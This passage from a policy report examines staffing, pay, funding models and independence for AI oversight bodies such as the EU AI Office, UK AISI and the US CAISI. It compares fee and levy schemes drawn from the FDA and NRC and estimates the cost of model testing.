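Marcelin's count of eight listed contact points among 27 countries in March 2026 is only a rough guide to readiness, because a country may have chosen its authority before appearing on the list, and a listed authority may have no one who can test an AI system. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, is a well-established regulator that has taken on duties under the AI Act. MLex (2026) quotes the CNIL's annual report on "limited resources relative to its growing workload". The CNIL issued 259 decisions in 2025, including 83 sanctions totalling nearly €487 million.

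When the Commission began its own enforcement of the AI Act, it said that effective enforcement would also depend on member states giving their authorities adequate resources (press release in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Member states have gained some time because the EU postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028.

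If each of the 27 EU countries hired only two AI testing specialists, they would need 54 in total, 50% more than the AI Office has in its safety unit. Most would be recruiting from the same small labor market. Smaller countries would do better to share a testing team, while each authority keeps the lawyers and inspectors who know its local companies.

### Pay, passports and clearances

The British terms below come from UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* and *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, and the European ones from Transformer's 2025 article. The American column describes the ordinary federal civil service, which has exceptions for some specialists.

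| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US federal agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly pay | $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax | £65,000 to £145,000, or about $88,000 to $196,000 | Up to just under $200,000 |
| Nationality | EU citizens | Almost any for technical roles; Commonwealth citizens, settled residents and a few others for the rest | Normally US citizens |
| Visas | Not needed | Sponsored for technical roles | Rarely an option |

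The British offers are high for a civil service because up to half of the pay is a "technical allowance". At the top level, UK AISI pays a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. It also contributes 28.97% of the base salary, about £21,600, to a pension. Even so, technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, at least five times the top British salary.

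Citizenship rules may limit the AI Office's hiring more than pay does. The office can hire only EU citizens, so it can't recruit an American or Indian engineer who already lives in Brussels. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists is very small, and that many move to the United States or to hubs such as London and Paris. UK AISI in London can hire these specialists too, and at least two people left the AI Office for it in 2025.

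Recruitment is also slow. Candidates wait several months and sometimes take another job in the meantime. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, says there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though probably no formal rule. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, until July 2026. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. By August 2026 it had about 145, according to Dagens PS, an increase of only about 20.

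Security vetting limits even the British approach. The two lower clearances that UK AISI mentions usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. An engineer hired from Canada can therefore work on ordinary model tests but may have to wait two years for access to secret material. In the United States, a tester without a clearance can't work with the classified cyber benchmarks under the June executive order, and generally only citizens can get one.

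### CAISI's directors

In April 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, gained a leadership team that included well-known researchers. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) lists five appointments, including Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, as head of AI safety.

Two years later the center had two directors in one month. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Collin Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. He had been director for only a few days. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over in April 2026 and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) names Arvind Raman as acting director. Raman also runs the National Institute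 of Standards and Technology, the center's parent body. The Associated Press found no permanent successor in place in November.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report that three more senior officials were to move to the White House. If CAISI has about 40 people, those three are a large part of its management.

The turnover matters more at CAISI than at an agency with legal powers, because CAISI has to negotiate access to each model and settle disputes about it. An acting director with another full-time job has less time for either. The center has also lost other staff, and a candidate with a good offer from industry may not want to join an agency whose last two directors lasted a few days and three months.

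### Paying more and borrowing people

UK AISI is the best evidence that special pay helps recruit technical staff. It had about 90 of them within two years, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. But it also had a London location, open recruitment, early access to unreleased models and no enforcement duties, so pay doesn't fully explain its hiring. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the institute was set up to work like a startup inside government. Some staff have left despite the pay, and UK AISI's careers page now describes Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director.

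A government that can't match industry pay can hire people for short periods. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants CAISI to recruit experts for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. An engineer might accept a large pay cut for two years but not for a career. Short stays suit model testing, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. They suit investigations less well, since everyone who started a two-year case could leave before it ends. The AI Office's new posts are contract positions, which have the same drawback if the contracts are short.

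### Moves between regulator and industry

People who know how to test frontier models often learned how at a frontier developer. Some still own shares in their old employer, and many could go back. US law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, so a recruit who owns shares in Anthropic has to sell them or avoid working on Anthropic's models. Selling may be difficult or expensive if the company is still private.

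Burns's removal shows how damaging a ban on former employees would be. CAISI has testing agreements with five companies, so a tester who stayed out of one company's cases could still work on the other four. A director would find it harder to stay out of one company's cases, because decisions about budgets and test methods affect all five. CAISI could reasonably require a candidate for director to sell any shares and let a deputy handle decisions about the former employer. But the report about Burns mentions only his past job, not any shares, and the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time.

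Staff who leave pose a different risk. Former US officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled. EU staff must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid it. These rules mainly limit influence and do much less to protect knowledge, such as which questions the authority asks and which tricks it misses. Changing the secret part of a test after a tester leaves would help, and it costs less than a long ban on working in industry. Even a one-year ban could cost an engineer more than $1 million in industry pay, and many would not join under that condition.

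### The Scientific Panel

The EU's Scientific Panel gives the AI Office and national authorities access to 60 outside experts, and its warnings can prompt the Office to evaluate a model. The AI Act requires the experts to be independent of AI developers and to publicly declare their interests. The panel first met in summer 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the arrangement is useful.

The expert panel won't replace many employees. If each of its 60 members gives ten working days a year, the panel provides 600 days, or 120 person-weeks. That is less than the work of three full-time staff, or enough for four of the 30-week reviews. The panel is more valuable for narrow questions, such as whether a result on virus design is alarming, where two days from the right scientist may be worth months from a generalist. Office staff still have to recognise when such a question needs to be asked.

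### Testing together

Governments can also share the work. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. Christoph describes a wider network, including the EU, Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea, that is developing shared methods for evaluation and documentation.

Suppose three governments each review the same 48 releases, and half of every review consists of tests that would be identical:

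- Separately: 3 × 48 × 30 = 4,320 person-weeks
- With shared tests: (48 × 15) + (3 × 48 × 15) = 2,880 person-weeks

Sharing saves a third of the work, about 11 full-time staff per government. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the three teams have to agree on the tests and protect each other's secrets. Developers may also refuse to let UK AISI pass its results to the EU, because the EU can fine them. The EU would then have to use its own powers to get the same evidence. Joint work is easiest on test methods, which contain no company secrets.

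Cooperation within the EU has fewer of these obstacles. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the department that houses the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, as Pisonero Hernández reports.

### AI tools for supervisors

Software can help most with the volume of logs. One person spending a minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, which is nearly as much work as a full model review. If an AI tool selects the most suspicious 5%, one person could read those 3,500 in about a week and a half.

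The tool will overlook some important messages, as METR's researchers found when they relied on AI agents for that investigation. Staff can estimate how many by reading a random sample of what the tool rejected. If they read 300 rejected messages and find nothing important, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rejected messages are important. But with 66,500 rejected messages, that could still mean missing up to about 665 important ones, and any one of them might show how the attack began.

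The authority should also avoid using a developer's model to look for that developer's failures. Staff could run two models from different companies over the same logs and read whatever either one flags. A third model, with published weights, could run on the authority's own computers, which would keep the evidence in-house.

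## Funding and independence

An authority also has to pay for its testers, investigators and computing. Whoever decides its budget can weaken supervision without changing a single rule.

| Source of money | What makes it rise or fall | Main risk to independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual appropriation | The legislature's yearly decision | Politicians can answer an unwelcome finding with a budget cut |
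| Fee per application | The number of models that developers submit | Companies that pay for reviews will want a say in how reviews work |
| Levy on the industry | A total set by law or by the authority, which the companies share | A few large payers may push for a smaller or gentler authority |
| Fines | The number of cases the authority wins | The authority gains by punishing |

Fines are the worst way to fund a regulator. A year of good compliance could leave it unable to pay its staff, and every penalty would look like fundraising. Governments usually avoid this by keeping the money themselves. The French data protection authority's fines, for example, go to the treasury and don't add to the authority's own limited resources.

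### Drug reviews and reactor licenses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and companies also pay yearly fees for approved drugs. Fees cover nearly half of the agency's budget and most of the cost of reviewing drugs. Companies pay the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee doesn't buy approval.

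The drug industry pays fees to the FDA and gets a timetable for reviews in return. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA and the industry have negotiated performance goals. The FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them, and 90% of priority applications within six.

There is good evidence that the fees sped up drug approvals. The FDA used them to hire more reviewers, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

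The evidence on leniency is more mixed. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the same year that faster access had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Both findings can be true, and Carpenter's result suggests that the deadline mattered more than the fees, since drugs approved well before the deadline were subject to the same fees.

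Congress sets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) budget each year, and the NRC must then recover nearly all of it from the companies it regulates, apart from some excluded activities. In fiscal 2025, it had to recover more than $800 million of its budget of about $944 million. Part of this comes from charges of about $318 an hour for licensing and inspection work, and most of the rest comes from annual fees, which are a little over $5 million per power reactor.

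Hourly charges make the applicant pay for a slow review, which gives the regulator little reason to hurry. A 2024 law roughly halved the hourly rate for applicants with advanced reactor designs. When reactors close, annual fees on the remaining ones have to cover the regulator's fixed costs, and their owners lobby for a smaller regulator. Congress capped those fees in 2019.

Neither model protects an agency from politics. The FDA needs Congress's permission to collect its fees, so during the shutdown in autumn 2025 it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee. The NRC gets almost all its funding from fees, but President Trump ordered it in May 2025 to rewrite its rules and removed one of its commissioners the following month without giving a cause.

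Fees per application would fit a licensing regime for AI. In the earlier example of 48 reviews a year at 30 person-weeks each, staff would cost about $240,000 per review, assuming $350,000 per employee per year. Adding $200,000 for computing would bring the fee to roughly $440,000, a tenth of the FDA's. But if developers released half as many models, income would drop from $21 million to $10.5 million, and the authority would still need people on duty for incident reports. A small laboratory that wanted to give its weights away might be unable to pay, though the law could waive the fee, as the FDA does for a small company's first application.

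### CAISI's $10 million

CAISI depends on appropriations. FedScoop reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years. But the wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* gives the center "up to" $10 million, out of at least $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, includes half of the loan in its estimate of CAISI's 2026 budget, which it puts at about $15 million.

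A loan is an odd way to fund permanent work. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that agencies had to repay at least half of new investments from February 2024, and that the rules moved toward full repayment in May 2025. If the first rule applies to CAISI, the center owes $5 million, half a year's appropriation. The fund is unlikely to help much again, because both chambers propose only $5 million for it to spend across the whole government in fiscal 2027.

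IFP estimated the funding CAISI would need to carry out everything the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan asks of it. A limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests and write baseline standards, but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" version would cost $84 million. The first four amounts in the table below are IFP's, and the last three follow from its percentages.

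| Item in the $84 million version | Cost in millions |
| --- | --- |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 |
| Leadership, support staff and overhead | $19.2 |
| Contracts and grants | $7.1 |
| Computing | $5.7 |

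IFP's estimate assumes every employee costs $350,000, including overhead such as offices and benefits. This overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers. At that rate, the limited version has about 57 people and the equipped version about 185.

IFP wants CAISI to have more money, so its figures deserve some caution. The bigger problem is that $84 million would fund a good testing body but doesn't include the cost of a regulator's work, such as licensing verifiers, investigating companies or defending an emergency order in court. The AI Action Plan gives CAISI testing, research and standards work, but none of these regulatory duties.

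Britain spends a similar amount. UK AISI's website lists its public funding as £66 million a year (about $89 million) as of 2025. IFP says the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match this as a share of total government spending, but that looks too high. British public spending is about £1.3 trillion and American federal spending is about $7 trillion, so the equivalent of £66 million is roughly $360 million, which is still 36 times CAISI's appropriation.

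### Waiting for fiscal 2027

The White House asked for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. That amount is close to IFP's limited version. The request includes $16 million for new work, such as rapid tests of frontier models and evaluations of Chinese ones. The administration wrote it before Anthropic announced Mythos.

Support for more funding is broad. In April ARI (2026) sent appropriators a letter whose signatories included the software company Workday, the Software & Information Industry Association and IFP. But the House appropriations bill would cut funding for NIST, the parent agency, and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Grace Meng, objected to the cuts, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriations Subcommittee Clears NASA Bill on Party-Line Vote*.

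Congress had not settled the matter by early December. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none. A stopgap law keeps most agencies at 2026 funding levels until December 11. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office has since asked Congress to attach a list of exceptions to another stopgap, which would last until March 31. That extension would leave the decision to the new Democratic majorities.

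A stopgap probably amounts to a cut for CAISI. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so unless some of it is left over, the center has gone from about $15 million a year to $10 million. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* notes that stopgaps also generally restrict new programs and can slow hiring, which would delay the $16 million expansion even if all of Congress supports it. If lawmakers pass no funding by the deadline, agencies send some staff home, so the bill for a reporting system with a 72-hour deadline should specify who reads the reports during a shutdown.

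The Senate has proposed $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which works to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is about 40 times what the US government gives CAISI to find out what AI models can do.

IFP suggests several ways to fund CAISI without going through Congress. NIST could shift money from its main research account, about 70% of which IFP considers flexible. The Commerce Department could use a fund for one-time expenses, and other agencies could buy tests from CAISI. Shifting NIST's money is complicated by a rule that Federal Budget IQ reports, under which agencies may not cut or redirect money for listed programs without the appropriations committees' approval. Selling tests to other agencies would make CAISI less independent,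 since the agency that pays for a test also chooses what to test.

IFP also supports the EPIC Act, which would set up a nonprofit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships without much harm, but it should not pay for evaluations if its donors include companies whose models CAISI tests.

### The office in a definition

The June and July versions of the Obernolte–Trahan plan have very different funding provisions. The June provisions come from the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* by Rep. Trahan's office, and the July provisions come from the bill itself.

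| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the work | CAISI, which the draft formally establishes in Commerce | A new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| How the law creates the office | A section of its own | One entry in the list of definitions |
| Money authorized | $100 million a year for 2027–2029 | None |
| Fees | From verification organizations and large developers | From large developers, for the cost of registration only |
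| Hiring | Power to hire technical experts and pay them above the normal federal scale | No special powers |

The office proposed in July would have more to do than CAISI would have had. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary must write three sets of rules and set up two confidential reporting channels. The office must also review every incident report from developers, and license and oversee the verifiers.

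The registration fee won't pay for work beyond the register itself, such as reading incident reports. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Under Secretary to charge large developers enough to "offset the expenses of administering this subsection", and the subsection covers only the yearly filing and the public list of companies. If two employees at $350,000 each ran the register and ten companies were on it, each company would pay $70,000.

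The importance of the missing $100 million is debatable. An authorization only permits Congress to spend, and the appropriations committees must still provide the money and can give less or nothing. They can also fund a body that no law has authorized, as they have with CAISI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the center still lacks formal authorization from Congress. So the July office could get a budget later, and the June draft did not guarantee one. The missing hiring powers are a more serious loss because appropriators can't easily make up for them. The fee power would also have given the office some income that didn't depend on annual appropriations.

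The gap may be a side effect of how the House divides its work. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that lawmakers split the draft so that each piece would go to the committee responsible for its subject. CAISI was placed in H.R. 9363, which cleared the Science Committee, while the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce. H.R. 9363 would give CAISI $20 million a year. Obernolte told a July hearing that it needed closer to $100 million, though he had withdrawn his own amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need.

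If both bills passed as written, Commerce would have a powerful office with no budget alongside a modestly funded one with no power over developers. The simplest fix would be to have the Under Secretary run CAISI and to restore the June draft's fees and hiring powers.

Trahan's November revision doesn't do this, as far as its published contents show. The changes that Lau and colleagues describe would give the office more work by widening incident reporting and adding audits.

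### A levy of a tenth of a percent

A levy could replace the missing appropriation. Press reports in mid-2026 put annualized revenue at more than $40 billion for OpenAI and more than $65 billion for Anthropic. These are unaudited run rates, which project a recent period's sales over a full year. Spreading $100 million over the two companies gives

$100 million / $105 billion ≈ 0.095%

or about two cents on a $20 monthly subscription. The companies could easily afford it. OpenAI would pay about $38 million and Anthropic about $62 million, and the rate would fall if Google and others joined.

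By the same calculation, Anthropic alone would provide 62% of the authority's budget. A voluntary contribution of that size would be a serious conflict of interest, so the law has to require payment, and the total has to stay the same when a company leaves the market or wins an argument with the regulator. The legislature should set the total, as it does for the NRC, and each company should only pay a share of it.

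Lawmakers would also have to choose what to base the levy on. The EU's Digital Services Act charges very large online platforms a yearly supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so a platform without a profit owes nothing. A similar rule for AI could exempt a developer that spends more than it earns, however capable its models are. Revenue is a better base, but a laboratory with nothing on sale would pay nothing, and Google would have to separate its AI revenue from the rest. A combination of revenue and AI spending would cover most cases, and the FRONTIER Act already requires companies to know both figures.

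The formula for calculating a regulator's fees should be set in the statute. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place temporarily. The AI Act has no such fee, so the AI Office depends on the EU budget.

New York's amended RAISE Act requires large developers to share the cost of the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already funds its supervision of banks and insurers by charging them. How much each developer pays will depend on the size of the office and how many companies register.

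### What a good test costs

IFP estimates computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, which may be too little. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute wants anyone reading a cyber result to consider how much computing the testers used. Otherwise, a weak test could distort the decision on whether to release a model.

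Suppose a hacking test has 50 tasks and the model gets 10 attempts at each, or 500 attempts in all. These prices are invented:

| Computing per attempt | Cost per model | Cost for 48 models a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | $10,000 | $480,000 |
| $400 | $200,000 | $9.6 million |

The second line would take nearly all of CAISI's appropriation for one type of risk. It exceeds the $5.7 million for computing in IFP's most generous version, which must also cover biology and everything else.

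An authority can save money by running the cheap test on all 48 models and the expensive test on only the 12 that look most worrying, for about $2.9 million. It should choose the 12 by running a few tasks at two or three budgets and seeing which models keep improving, not by their scores on the cheap test, which may be too low. A model that solves 10% of the tasks at $20 and 30% at $100 needs the expensive test, while one that stays at 10% probably doesn't.

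A regulator's testing budget should also take into account what an attacker could spend. A criminal group with $1 million could afford 2,500 attempts at $400 each against a single target, so a regulator that stops after ten attempts learns little about how likely the group is to succeed.

Developers could supply the computing for free, since they own the servers. Testers who accept this as a favor depend on the company, as METR does for some of its model access. If the law required developers to provide a stated amount, testers would not have to rely on favors. The authority would still need some machines of its own for secret test questions and for models with published weights.

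### Who appoints, who removes

A well-funded authority can still lack independence. CAISI is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American companies sell abroad. Evaluation and promotion can mix, as when the Commerce Secretary used the results of the DeepSeek evaluation to advertise American AI. UK AISI is part of a government ministry, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants more European companies to build and use AI.

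Nuclear power offers a precedent for separating the roles: the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the NRC. A separate agency for AI would have a clearer purpose and its own budget line, but it would need years to recruit and set up, and it would lose NIST's laboratories and reputation. The move is probably not worth the disruption for a testing body, though the case is stronger for an office that can take a product off the market.

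The July bill would give the Under Secretary little independence from the Secretary of Commerce, who would make the appointment alone. The department's other under secretaries need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. The bill sets no term and no grounds for removal. The Secretary would also issue the emergency orders, so an official who thought an order was political would be objecting to the person who could dismiss them. The version of H.R. 9363 that the House Science Committee (2026) considered in June gives CAISI's director no more protection, though it requires relevant experience.

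A fixed term and Senate confirmation would help protect a regulator's independence, mainly by making a removal public and awkward, but they wouldn't make it impossible. The President removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission even though members serve five-year terms and a statute lists the grounds for dismissing them.

### The right to publish

A body that can't give orders has influence mainly through what it publishes. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek reached companies that were deciding whether to use DeepSeek's models, and other researchers could check the methods.

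In June 2026 the White House reportedly directed CAISI to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models. The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that the administration was reining in the testing unit over national security concerns. On June 26 Sen. Budd's office (2026) published a letter about the reported directive from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, to two White House officials. He asked them to let the center continue its work and publish "to the extent possible". Budd was not an opponent of the administration's security policy and supported a larger role for the NSA. He argued that open results help researchers, and that CAISI's public comparisons had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

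There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret. A report that one model can break into a particular kind of industrial controller helps criminals choose a model and a target. That risk justifies removing details or delaying publication until the flaw has a fix. But customers need to know before they buy whether a model follows planted instructions or has weak safeguards, so the risk doesn't justify withholding those findings.

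CAISI had no legal right to publish, so it had no legal grounds for an appeal. METR now has more freedom to publish at Anthropic than the government's testers seem to have had in June. Congress could give CAISI a similar position by requiring it to publish each evaluation within, say, 90 days, unless a named official certifies in writing that a specific passage would endanger security. The appropriations and intelligence committees would get the full version. An administration could still withhold a report under that rule, but an official would have to sign the decision.
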